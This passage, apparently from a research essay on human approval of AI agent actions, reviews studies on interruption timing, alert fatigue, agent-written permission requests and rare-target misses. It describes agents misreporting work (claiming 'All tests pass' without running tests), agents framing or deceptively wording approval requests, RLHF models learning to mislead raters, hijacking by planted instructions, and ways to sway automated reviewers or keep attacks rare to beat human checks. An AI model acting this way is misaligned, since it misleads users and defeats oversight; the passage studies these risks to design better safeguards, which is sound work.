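| On opening the first page | 44.8% |
| Switching to another site | 46.3% |
| Moving the mouse to close the window | 74.5% |
| Typing the summary | 77.9% |
| During the video | 79.4% |
| Copying the payment code | 87.2% |

Workers could easily ignore the message by clicking neither of its buttons, because it did not block the page. An approval request is harder to ignore, since the agent may do nothing until it gets an answer. A busy user is therefore more likely to click something, perhaps without much thought. Workers who responded at busy moments moved the mouse faster and more directly to a button, which the researchers interpret as a sign that they had read and thought less.

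In both experiments, the interrupted task was unrelated to the message; a seven-digit code, for example, doesn't help someone judge a permission. The results therefore show the harm from divided attention without any benefit from context. They apply most directly to someone like the manager writing her speech, who knows the rota but can't easily recall it at that moment. A person watching and waiting for the agent is more like the workers waiting for a page to load, who ignored the message least.

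This suggests that agents should hold their requests until the user finishes a sentence or switches windows. Browsers cannot do this with a certificate warning, because the user is waiting for the page. A paused agent does no harm while it waits, although the work takes longer.

### Alerts at the moment of prescribing

Drug alerts in medical software are a parallel case with a much longer record. When a doctor orders a drug, the software checks it against the patient's file and interrupts if the patient is allergic to it or takes another drug that interacts with it. The alert concerns one order for one patient, and it deliberately comes before the doctor has finished. *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* cites research that found tools effective when they gave a recommendation at the time of the decision.

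Doctors still override most of these alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates between 46.2 and 96.2 per cent. But in many of the studies, pharmacists or doctors also checked the overrides against patients' charts and clinical guidelines, and they judged between 29.4 and 100 per cent of them appropriate. The share judged appropriate was at least 63.4 per cent for allergy alerts, but ranged from zero to 95 per cent for alerts about two interacting drugs. Doctors' most common reasons for overriding included that they would monitor the patient and that the patient had taken the drug before without trouble.

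The second reason draws on the kind of knowledge that someone in the middle of a task should have. Many overrides may therefore be sound even when the override rate is high, and the same is true of approvals. Others may be serious mistakes. All five of the studies that looked at adverse drug events linked inappropriate overrides to an increase in them.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested whether clinicians override alerts because they have too much information to sort through or because an alert loses its effect as they get used to it. The data came from 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York between January 2010 and June 2013, and covered about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care and 326,000 drug alerts.

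Clinicians were 30 per cent less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit. They were also 10 per cent less likely to accept one for each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. The number of patients or visits a year made no detectable difference. Clinicians generally did not respond less to new reminders as the months passed. Of the six new reminders that Ancker and colleagues could follow, only the one for flu vaccination had a response that peaked early and then fell, probably because patients had begun to get the vaccine elsewhere.

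These results support the idea of overload, but they provide less evidence about interruptions than they seem to. They compare clinicians' average rates, so they cannot show that the same clinician becomes less careful as reminders pile up during a visit. Visits per year is a poor measure of how rushed someone is at a given moment, and the researchers had no data on time pressure or multitasking. The reminders also usually appeared when a clinician opened a patient's record, before most of the work had begun. The drug alerts came in the middle of an order, but clinicians accepted fewer than 1 per cent of them, so any further decline would have been hard to detect.

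Clinicians who overrode a reminder the first time overrode later repeats for the same patient 87.9 per cent of the time, against 51.9 per cent for those who had accepted the first. For drug alerts, the rates were 99.9 and 58.4 per cent. Habit may explain this, but the same question about the same patient often deserves the same answer. When an agent asks again and nothing relevant has changed, its user likewise learns that the answer is already settled.

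It also seems to matter whether a request relates to what the person is doing. A hospital clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described opening a patient's chart for one specific purpose and getting an alert about updating the resuscitation information, which was important but unrelated to that purpose. An agent's request at least concerns a task the user assigned.

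Clinicians do accept some specific alerts. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers an alert for patients whose genes affect how their bodies process certain anti-inflammatory painkillers. Clinicians accepted it 1,479 times out of 2,361, and the rate stayed between 60 and 66 per cent every year from 2020 to 2024. They accepted it 40 per cent of the time when the patient had taken such painkillers before and, by subtraction, 96 per cent of the time (912 out of 949) when the patient had not. This difference is hard to explain if clinicians were dismissing the alert unread. They seem to have treated past use, rightly or wrongly, as evidence about the risk.

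Drug alerts differ from agent approval requests in who made the decision. A doctor has already chosen the drug when the alert appears, so she has her reasons in mind, and overriding the alert means keeping to her own plan. In an approval request, the agent chose the action, and the user may not have thought about it. The user may find it easier to refuse because she has no decision of her own to defend, but she also has fewer reasons ready to judge the action by. A drug alert also contains an objection, whereas an approval request usually presents the action as the next step. Override rates in hospitals are therefore a poor guide to how many bad actions an agent's user would approve.

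### When to stop and ask

If some moments are better than others, software might be able to calculate when to ask. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, began by watching eight people use agents for jobs such as planning a trip and processing invoices. When something had gone wrong, people usually confirmed that the result was wrong, looked back through the steps to diagnose the error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the work. Confirming every step takes a lot of time, but if the user checks only at the end, an early mistake can spoil everything after it.

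The researchers turned this into a model that minimises the user's expected time. Suppose she has confirmed everything up to step *i* and will next check at step *j*. In slightly simplified notation, the expected time from there to the end of the task is:

T(i, j) = c + p · V(j) + Σ q(m) · [d(m) + f + r(m, j) + V(m − 1)]

Here *c* is the time she needs to confirm the work at step *j*, and *p* is the probability that the agent has made no error since step *i*. V(j) is the shortest expected time from step *j* to the end. The sum covers every step *m* where the first error could have occurred, and q(m) is the probability that it occurred there. If it did, she spends d(m) inspecting the steps up to the error and *f* explaining the correction, the agent spends r(m, j) redoing the work from *m* to *j*, and she continues from the last good step, *m* − 1. The software works backwards from the final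 step, which she always checks, to find the best next check from each step.

In one of Zhou and colleagues' test tasks, the agent filled a shopping cart in eight steps. Each step had an 87.5 per cent chance of success and took 20 seconds to redo, so the agent had a 34 per cent chance of getting all eight right. If the first step goes wrong and the user checks only at the end, the agent needs 160 seconds to redo everything. If she checks after the second step, it needs 40. Zhou and colleagues based the per-step success rate on trial runs, and the resulting 34 per cent is close to the roughly 30 per cent accuracy they report for agents on multi-step benchmarks. If each step succeeded 99 per cent of the time, the agent would get all eight right 92 per cent of the time, and there would be less reason to stop and check.

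Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise a simulated agent that went shopping, edited images and played a cooking game. With checks at times the model chose, people finished in an average of 229 seconds, 13.5 per cent faster than the 265 seconds with one check at the end. Thirty-nine of the 48 preferred the intermediate checks. These checks saved about 29 per cent of the time when the error came early and 2 per cent when it came in the middle, but added 4.5 per cent when it came late. The user study did not test other schedules, such as a single check halfway, so it shows that some intermediate checks are better than none, but not that the model needs to choose when they happen.

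The finding most relevant to judgement is that each confirmation took 38 per cent less time, because people had to think only about the latest steps. One participant said that with a single check at the end, "I don't know which step to check". So asking in the middle of the agent's task does have the advantage that people have less to reconstruct.

But the model counts only time, and it assumes that a user who checks will always notice an error. In the first study, people failed to identify an existing error in five of 40 trials. In three of these, they had noticed that the cooking game looked wrong but expected the agent to fix it later. Half-finished work often looks wrong, so people can mistake a real error for something the agent hasn't finished. If users caught only one error in seven, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, each check would take as long but save far less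 time, and the best schedule could be quite different.

The participants also had good reason to look carefully, because six of their seven trials contained an error, and they had little time to tire in a session of about 15 minutes. They checked the agent's work after it had acted, which is fine for a shopping cart but too late for an email. Zhou and colleagues suggest extending the model to count financial and other harm as well as time, and exploring compulsory checks for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is.

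### Coming back to a waiting request

Many users are not watching when the agent asks for approval. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues scrolled through YouTube while Codex worked in the background. Another gave an agent its instructions, did something else, and came back only to look at what it had built.

A user who returns to a waiting request may have her attention free, like Jenkins and colleagues' participants just after they had finished with the code. But she now lacks the context, so she has to remember exactly what she asked for, find out what the agent has done since, and work out why it proposed this step. People in Zhou and colleagues' first study did something similar when they checked a finished run, often skimming the whole history to get the general picture and then going through it again from the beginning. A user who finds a single line and an Allow button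 can more easily just click Allow, and if the agent has been idle for an hour, she will be keen to get it moving.

None of these experiments tested approvals after an absence, so we don't know how much walking away harms people's judgement. The organised display that Hossain and colleagues tested would probably help, because it restates the user's restriction. Answering with it takes about half a minute, which is a lot to ask of someone in the middle of a sentence but reasonable for someone who has just sat down to check on the agent.

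### Time to think

Even people working with the agent who have plenty of context need time to use that context. In Dissanayake and colleagues' coding experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught a hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone on fixing the defect. But participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they caught the defect (62 per cent against 43), as one would expect if they had stopped to read and think.

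One task shows what that thinking involved. The agent wrote code to total a member's charges, but the code ignored refunds. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor a sensible test with a cancelled charge would have revealed this. A test with a charge and an equal refund would have, because the total should be zero. Anyone who knows what a refund is could come up with that test, but only by stopping to ask what might have gone wrong. In 35 of the 71 tasks with a hidden defect, participants produced evidence that could reveal it, but in five of those 35 they did not recognise what the evidence showed.

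A pause may be a sign of thought, but Dissanayake and colleagues' results give little hope that software could use such signs to sense when a user is ready for a question. Participants wore smart glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that recorded heart and breathing measures. Overall, people moved their eyes less often in tasks where they fixed the defect. But among the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed another, this difference was not reliable, and the difference in how often their gaze settled on something reversed. The heart and breathing measures did not distinguish success from failure. These measures were averages over whole tasks, which could hide short lapses. For now, the ordinary events that Jenkins and colleagues used, such as a page loading or a video ending, look like a better guide to when someone is free.

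### Watching the agent work

A person watching an agent has no other task to distract her, but the display itself may divide her attention. Tang and colleagues used recordings of Operator that had two panels, one showing the agent's plan in text and the other showing its actions on screen. Eight participants described switching back and forth between the panels, often missing actions because the screen changed so quickly. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice.

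Participants were more attentive when the agent asked them a direct question. When a prompt asked them to confirm an action, such as placing an order, they almost always examined it first. This is some of the better evidence for approval requests, which give a distracted supervisor one thing to look at. However, it rests on the researchers' observations rather than a count, and the prompts were much rarer than a coding agent's requests.

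People can examine a request carefully and still decide badly. When Tang and colleagues tested Operator without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the 16 manipulative designs by itself and stopped to ask the user in the other five. With a supervisor, people avoided each of those 11 designs at least 90 per cent of the time. For the other five, the rates ranged from 25 to 82 per cent and averaged 54. If the recordings contained the same pauses, people did worst where the agent had left the decision to them. People also found these five designs the hardest when working alone, avoiding them 33 per cent of the time on average. Supervision therefore helped, but nearly half of these manipulations still succeeded.

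Some participants were happy for the agent to fill in forms but wanted it to pause when there were several reasonable options. One asked for the top three choices instead of a decision to confirm. This would change a busy user's incentives, because choosing any of the three lets the work continue, whereas with Allow and Deny, only Allow reliably does. It would help less with an action such as deleting a folder, where the real alternative is to keep the folder.

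### Interrupting instead of approving

Users can also stop answering requests and step in when they see a problem. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reprints Anthropic's report on how people use Claude Code. New users approved every action automatically in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users, according to Blockchain News.

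Experienced users approve fewer individual actions and interrupt more. According to CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic's explanation is that they stop reviewing each action and intervene when necessary. But The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* says that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

Interruptions may have increased partly because a user who reviews every action can object by clicking Deny, while a user who has turned on automatic approval has to interrupt. Experienced users may also give the agent harder jobs, which need more correction. Anthropic points out that Claude Code asks about each action by default, so some of the shift to automatic approval may be people changing the settings to suit themselves. None of these figures measures how many harmful actions people stopped, whether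 by denying or by interrupting.

Interrupting the agent avoids some of the problems of a badly timed request, because the user chooses the moment and is already thinking about the agent's work. But she has to be watching and notice the problem without a prompt, and if she does nothing, the action goes ahead. Among the longest-running sessions, the time Claude Code worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months, and few people will watch a screen for that long. Even those who do may be too late, because an agent can send an email or delete a folder before anyone can interrupt.

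## Does it matter that the agent writes the request?

If nobody can stop an action once it starts, the user has to judge it from the request, which the agent may have written. Research on security warnings offers little help here, because whoever writes a warning usually gains nothing from the user's click. Chrome's designers, for example, had no stake in whether someone went on to a site with a faulty certificate. Companies train agents to finish tasks, however, and an agent often cannot finish without approval, so the request may come from the program whose work stops if the user refuses.

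### A budget with salaries in it

Suppose the agent asks to email Dana Ortiz a budget spreadsheet whose second sheet lists everyone's salary. The agent could mislead the user by omission if it writes "Send the finished budget to Dana", which is true but doesn't mention the salaries. It could frame the action favourably by adding that Dana needs the figures today and that this is the last step. It could make an honest error by writing that the file contains only department totals, having never opened the second sheet. Or it could deliberately deceive the user by writing "only department totals" after reading the salaries.

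An agent can write a misleading request by honest mistake, but deception requires a hostile agent, one that an attacker has hijacked or that pursues its own goals. The user can't tell the two apart by reading the request, because the wording is the same in both cases.

Many dangerous actions involve no hostility. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take one: it shows more initiative than the user wanted, it misjudges what the action will affect, planted instructions hijack it, or it pursues a goal of its own. When Anthropic described auto mode, it said it was not seeing the last of these in practice. It tuned auto mode's reviewer for excess initiative and honest mistakes, because its own testing had produced examples of both. In one case a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. That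 job could have belonged to someone else. If the agent had asked first, its request might well have read "Cancel your job", repeating the mistake of assuming the job was the user's.

### Reasons from app developers

Permission requests in phone apps are the nearest precedent. When an app requests the user's location, the phone's operating system shows the prompt and the developer can add a reason. Unlike someone writing a security warning, the developer usually wants the user to agree.

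Tan and colleagues tested the reasons given in iPhone data requests in 2014, soon after Apple introduced them. *Approximate vs Precise* (Berke and Johnson, 2026) reports that 772 smartphone users responded online to requests for six kinds of data, and granted more requests when a reason was included, whatever it said. If people treated agents the same way, an agent's explanation would raise approval even if it were uninformative.

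Berke and Johnson's own experiment found no such effect among 2,579 Android users in the United States. Each person answered location requests from a wallpaper app, a local news app and a ride-hailing app. Each request gave no reason, an informative one, an empty one ("Your location is needed for app functionality") or one that mentioned advertising. People refused the wallpaper app 42.9 per cent of the time and the ride-hailing app 2.4 per cent of the time, but the reasons made no detectable difference to their choices.

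Most people apparently did not take in the reason, since only 32 per cent could identify the last one they had seen. Berke and Johnson found no effect among that 32 per cent either. But they checked only the ride-hailing app, which nearly everyone allowed, so a reason could hardly have raised approval further. Smith and Jain (2027) also report in *When Android Apps Request Location with a Reason* that reasons did not change decisions. Their experiment had the same number of participants and a very similar design, so it is probably the same experiment and not a second confirmation. They also report that reasons that did not mention advertising could improve people's opinion of Android.

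People may have learned to skip such reasons in the years since 2014. They may also have already known why a ride-hailing app needs their location, and so learned nothing from the reason. An agent's user often knows less about why a request is needed. She may not know why a task about invoices requires a change to her network settings, so she has more cause to read the agent's explanation but is less able to judge it.

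Some wording changes people's decisions. In *The Power of Words* (Elbitar, Hart and Bugiel, 2025), 960 people each answered four imagined permission requests assembled from phrases common in real apps. A specific purpose, such as scanning documents, did not detectably raise approval compared with a vague one. The odds of approval were 1.43 times as high when the request included an unsupported promise that the app would not collect personal data or send it outside the phone. In the published model, this raises approval of the plainest request from about 64 to 72 per cent. A reminder that users could change their minds later raised the odds by a factor of 1.28. A pointer to the privacy policy made people feel better informed, although it contained no information about the request.

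Persuasive wording did not always help developers. The polite phrase "we would like" lowered approval, perhaps because it made the permission sound optional.

An agent's equivalents of the effective phrases would be "I have made a backup" and "you can undo this". Both describe the risk rather than the purpose, and the user usually can't check either from the request. An agent can also be wrong about both without intending to deceive, for instance if the backup failed halfway. Elbitar and colleagues tested imagined apps, so the effect may differ in size for a real agent. Still, their results suggest that designers should worry more about unsupported reassurance than about a badly explained purpose.

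*SCOPE*, by Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026; not the Wang who surveyed agent systems), gives some idea of how often each problem occurs. The researchers manually examined 600 popular apps from the Chinese market and recorded which parts of each app's code used the data it requested. They triggered 1,031 permission requests, 873 of which developers had explained. Of those explanations, 246 left out some of the ways the app used the data, and 18 used manipulative language, such as insisting without justification that the app could not work normally unless the user granted the permission. One navigation app's explanation listed planning routes and finding nearby vehicles as reasons for using the user's location, but left out an advertising component that also read it.

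So omission was about 14 times as common as manipulation, and the true gap may be larger, because the researchers could detect an undisclosed use only if it happened while they were testing. Wang, Zhou and colleagues point out that developers often don't know in detail what the components they build into an app do, so some may have left out the advertising because they didn't know about it. A rule that requires honest explanations would not prevent omissions like these, or those of an agent that never opened the second sheet.

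### "All tests pass"

The best evidence about how agents describe their own actions comes from the reports they write after finishing a job. These reports are not approval requests. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined 5,851 real coding sessions from the SWE-chat collection and compared the agents' closing reports with the software's log of their actions. In the 5,115 sessions where this was possible, the average report referred to 9.4 per cent of the actions.

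This result is less bad than it sounds, because most of it reflects how short the reports were. A typical session contained 59 actions, and a typical report made four claims. The method matched each claim to at most one action, so "I updated the twelve test files" would count as reporting one action. Brevity was also of little use in telling good work from bad. The share of actions left out was only about 1.6 percentage points higher when developers later changed or removed the agent's code.

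An approval request covers a single action, so the one-in-eleven figure has no direct counterpart there. The false claims are more relevant. A human coder checked 99 claims against the logs and found support for only 36. The sample was not representative, because the researchers drew it from claims that simple matching could not settle and spread it across the verdicts a model had given. In one report, the agent claimed "All tests pass" after searching the text of the test files but never running them. In another, it claimed to have sent its changes to the shared repository, but the log contained no such step.

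Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich think the agent may well have believed these false statements about its work rather than made them up. Such statements would do more damage in an approval request. Suppose an agent writes "All tests pass. Deploy to production?" when some tests fail. The request describes the deployment accurately, but the user's main reason to allow it is false.

The researchers also found that when agents departed from their plans, the reports tended to resemble the plan more than what the agents did. That would be a worrying kind of favourable framing, but the measure itself produces part of the pattern. If the log contains every planned step in the planned order, anything in the report that matches the plan also matches the log. The report can therefore score closer to the plan than to the log only when the agent has departed from the plan. Controlling for length, as the researchers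 did, doesn't remove this effect.

### Explanations that people can check

Even the best explanation an agent can give may lead people to agree with it more without helping them notice when it is wrong. Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) by asking people to label beer and book reviews as positive or negative and to answer questions from the American law-school admission test. An AI about as accurate as the participants gave them a recommendation and its confidence in it. Some participants also saw an explanation.

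Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any task. For beer reviews and law-school questions, explaining only the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For book reviews, the explanation helped even when the AI was wrong, possibly because most people could easily see its mistakes. Another version of the explanations added an argument for the second-best answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as the researchers had hoped, but were no more accurate overall.

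Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) offer a reason for such results in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the effort of accepting it. If following an explanation takes about as much work as doing the task, many people will do neither. In their experiments, a simulated AI suggested which of four exits led out of a maze, and it was right 80 per cent of the time. Some people saw only the suggested exit, and others also saw the AI's route highlighted. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

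In small and medium mazes, highlighting the route did not change how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, people shown the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Solving a maze that size takes a long time, but following a coloured line until it hits a wall is fairly quick. Explanations also helped more when they were easier to follow, and people accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned more money.

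When an answer in the maze task was wrong, its explanation was visibly wrong too, which is often not true of an agent's prose. If an agent writes "this folder contains only temporary files", the sentence looks the same whether it is true or false, and the user has to open the folder to find out. A list of the folder's contents, taken from the file system, would work more like the highlighted route in the maze. An explanation reduces misplaced reliance when it makes the request easier to check, which a bare assurance doesn't do.

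More recent experiments mostly fit this account. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 people visual puzzles. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent. Adding an explanation, in words or as a heatmap, barely changed their accuracy (48.8 per cent) but made them more confident. On law-school admission questions, however, people who read a language model's explanation agreed with its right answers more often than people who saw only the answer (89.2 against 62.5 per cent). They were also more likely to find the right answer when the model was wrong (47.5 against 27.5 per cent).

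The difference may arise because readers can check a verbal argument against the question in front of them, but need effort to match a description of a visual pattern to the picture. Cohen and colleagues had only 20 people in each group, though, and even the best-supported group failed to correct more than half of the model's mistakes.

### One side or both

The results are less encouraging when people can't check the answer themselves. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recruited high-school graduates to judge answers to difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for judging correctly. The table shows the results for three of the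 five groups. The rates for wrong answers are calculated from the published accuracy figures.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Answer and reasons in its favour | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Answer and reasons for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Reasons in favour of an answer made people accept more answers, right or wrong. People given reasons on both sides accepted as many answers as people given no explanation, but more of the answers they accepted were right. With 25 people in each group, a difference of five or six points could easily be chance. Palod and colleagues say that only the two-sided explanation truly improved people's ability to tell right from wrong. Yet people who read the model's full working were just as accurate overall as those given the two-sided explanation, at 60.4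 per cent, though they accepted more right answers and more wrong ones.

An agent that justifies its own request normally gives reasons to approve it. Software could also require a reason against approval, such as "Dana's address has not appeared in your mail since June". A second model would probably be a better author for that reason. In this experiment, one model answered the problems and another wrote the arguments, so the results show the effect of one-sided wording even when the writer is not defending its own work.

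### Learning to sound right

Training could make one-sided wording more persuasive over time without anyone intending it. Developers commonly train language models on human ratings, so the models produce more of what people approve. If the raters cannot tell a correct answer from one that only sounds correct, training rewards both.

Wen and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the problem in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave human evaluators limited time to judge models' answers to programming problems and questions about long passages. Nobody told the models to mislead, but after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the evaluators accepted a larger share of the wrong answers. They also approved more answers overall, although the answers were correct no more often than before.

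Those models are now several generations old, and the experiment did not involve approval requests. But the same incentive would arise if a company trained an agent on its users' approval decisions. Requests that people approve quickly would become more common, some because they are clear and others because they leave out details that would make people hesitate. A developer using approvals as training data could reduce this risk by scoring requests on whether they matched what the action did, rather than on whether the user approved them.

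### Taking the wording away from the agent

System-written requests are a simple answer to much of this. When software prints the recipient, the attachment and the amount directly from the tool call, the agent cannot frame the request favourably or misstate which file it is about to send.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tested 15 language models as approvers. The models caught 30 per cent of harmful requests when they read the agent's own descriptions and 98 per cent when they read system-written cards, though with the cards they also refused 16 per cent of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. No people took part, so the result is evidence about how to improve automated review and only suggests what a person might catch.

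A person may gain less, because the discrepancy has to be on the screen and she also has to notice it. A system-written request can also leave things out. "Send email to Dana Ortiz with attachment budget-2027.xlsx" is accurate but doesn't mention the salaries, because software that only prints the tool call doesn't read the file. For the cancelled job, the request would correctly identify the job being cancelled, but it wouldn't show that this was the wrong job or that the agent had guessed. Better software could also look up and print the job's owner, and displays built from recorded events can show where a file came from. But someone has to decide in advance which facts matter for each kind of action, and an agent can combine tools in ways nobody anticipated.

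Having software write the request therefore removes errors about what the action is more reliably than errors about the circumstances that make it right or wrong. This is still useful, and if the agent's description of the action conflicts with the software's, the user also knows to believe the software's.

### What the automated reviewer reads

Anthropic went further with auto mode, in which the reviewing model reads the user's messages and the agent's bare tool calls. The software removes the agent's messages to the user, its descriptions of the calls, and the results from files, web pages and commands.

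Anthropic gave several reasons for not showing the reviewer the agent's messages or the results of its calls. An agent could persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved the action earlier. Planted instructions enter a session through files and web pages, so a reviewer that never sees them is harder to hijack. And when Anthropic tried including the agent's messages and the results of its calls, the reviewer did worse on a test of actions that went beyond what users wanted. Anthropic suspects that a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent's framing less chance to influence the decision. A version without the user's messages missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things people had plainly asked for.

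The reviewer can look beyond the command itself. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the script's contents are in the agent's own tool calls, and the reviewer is supposed to judge what the script would do. The reviewer has no such record for a script that came with somebody else's project. Anthropic's default rules block running code copied from outside sources, which is sensible when the reviewer doesn't know what the code contains.

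Anthropic acknowledges that if an agent tries to delete a job called abc123 and the user never mentioned that name, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found it by a proper search or made it up. The same problem arises with any action that is legitimate but odd. Suppose a user asks an agent to free some disk space, and it proposes to delete a folder called client-archive. Without an explanation, a careful reviewer should refuse, even though the agent may have compared the folder with another one, found every file identical, and chosen the safest deletion available.

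Auto mode appears to block little ordinary work by mistake. In a test on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, it wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of the harmless ones. But most of those calls must have been routine. The request involving the client-archive folder is one of a small group of unusual requests, which auto mode could wrongly block much more often without noticeably raising the average.

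AWS, by contrast, wants human reviewers to see the agent's reasoning, and some users ask for it too. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because an automated reviewer can read the whole sequence of calls and needs protection from persuasion, while a person who joins partway through may not understand the action without being told its purpose.

One compromise is to show the agent's reason separately from the facts. Kodathala and colleagues designed a card on which trusted software describes the action and the agent's explanation appears in a separate box marked as untrusted. The label alone may protect people no better than the chatbot warnings that Ibrahim and colleagues tested.

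It would help more if the software checked the agent's reason. If the agent writes "This folder is a duplicate," a computer can check that in seconds, and the request could then show that both folders contain the same 212 files. The user would get the explanation that makes an odd deletion reasonable without having to take the agent's word for it. Software can't check other reasons, such as that Dana needs the budget today. Only the user or Dana can say whether that is true, and the user would do better to ignore it when deciding about the attachment.

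## What the rarity of harmful requests does to scrutiny

A user will nearly always be right to allow an approval request, regardless of who writes it or what she is doing when it arrives. Users are also nearly always right to click through a certificate warning, and this similarity may matter more than the differences between the two. Psychologists have found that people miss more of what they are looking for when it seldom appears, which they call the prevalence effect. It differs from habituation because it can affect people who still look at every item.

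### Targets that seldom appear

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed in 2005 that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Participants searched displays somewhat like X-ray images of luggage and reported whether each contained a target. They missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the displays had one, 16 per cent when a tenth did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. The researchers thought that after many correct answers of "no target", people give up each search sooner, often before they would have found anything.

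Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected that people often saw the target but had already pressed the wrong key. They asked 20 people to look for a tool, such as a hammer or a saw, among pictures of toys, birds, clothes and fruit. Half of the participants could press another key to reverse their previous answer. People without that key missed 10 per cent of the tools when half the displays had one, and 31 per cent when only 2 per cent did. People with the key missed 4 per cent and 10 per cent. Their misses still more than doubled, and a group of ten is too small to rule out a real rise, so Fleck and Mitroff go too far in concluding that rarity doesn't matter when people can correct themselves. But people did use the key to recover nearly two-thirds of the rare tools they had first missed.

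An agent could similarly hold an approved email for ten seconds before sending it. This would help a user who notices the word "payroll" just after clicking Allow, but not one who never looked at the file name. Only slowing people down seems to help less. When Wolfe and colleagues later penalised very fast answers, people took longer but still missed many of the rare targets. The delays that worked in Bravo-Lillo and colleagues' dialog boxes also drew attention to the important line.

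People may miss a rare kind of target even when targets in general are common. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players search luggage for 78 forbidden items. Players spotted 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of the 30 rarest, which appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. Players may have missed the rarest items partly because they were less familiar with them. Still, a user who regularly rejects an agent's unnecessary purchases could miss its one request to delete a backup.

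Radiologists and airport screeners also miss more targets when targets are rare, despite their training, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026). *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried. The only one that helped people find rare targets was to include bursts of trials in which targets were frequent and people learned whether each answer was right. It also produced more false alarms. In the 2026 experiments, researchers scattered test trials with known targets through the search and told people how they had done. People then missed fewer rare targets, but the improvement was mainly for the kind of target used in the tests.

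A company could do the same with approvals by planting dangerous-looking requests that do nothing, then telling users whether they caught each one. But practice at spotting dangerous shell commands might not help users notice a wrong recipient, and they would have more requests to answer.

### Rare attacks in an inbox

Emails are more like approval requests than luggage is, because each one requires a decision about something specific in the middle of other work. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) had each participant handle 300 emails in a simulated clerical job involving sensitive personal information. Attacks made up 1, 5 or 20 per cent of the emails, and were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1 per cent rate. Accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of prevalence, so each halving of the attack rate reduced accuracy by about the same amount. However, three rates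 are weak evidence for the shape of a curve, and each person in the 1 per cent group saw only three attacks.

Some studies have not found a prevalence effect. Wei (2023), in *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, used real emails with phishing rates of 1, 3, 5 and 20 per cent and found no significant difference in how many phishing emails people missed, how well they told phishing from genuine email, or how readily they called an email phishing. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* also reports no prevalence effect, even among novices, and suggests that the task may have been too easy. A very hard task could also hide the effect. Sarno and Neider (2021), in *So Many Phish, So Little Time*, found that low prevalence and a heavy email load can both influence how people classify emails, but their participants detected phishing at close to chance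 levels throughout, so they had little accuracy to lose. The prevalence effect is well established for visual search and likely, but less certain, for messages.

Sawyer and Hancock describe what they call a prevalence paradox, in which software that filters out more attacks makes people more likely to miss the ones that get through. Whether this applies to agents depends on what automated review does with suspicious actions. Suppose that one proposed action in a hundred is harmful. If the reviewer blocks 89 per cent of the harmful actions, as auto mode did in Anthropic's study, and a person checks everything else, only about one in 900 of the requests she sees is harmful. If the reviewer instead lets routine actions run and sends her the doubtful ones, she sees a higher share of harmful requests than she would without automated review.

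Attackers can also exploit the effect. Sawyer and Hancock consider attackers who keep their attacks rare on purpose, to defeat the human operator instead of the software. Someone who had hijacked an agent could have it make dozens of harmless requests before the harmful one.

### Prevalence in the agent experiments

The experiments on agents disagree about how well people judge requests, and they also differ in how many of the requests were harmful.

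| Study and group | Harmful share of requests seen | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, testers | One per session | 13.6% |
| Yan, asked every time | 39% | 59.7% |
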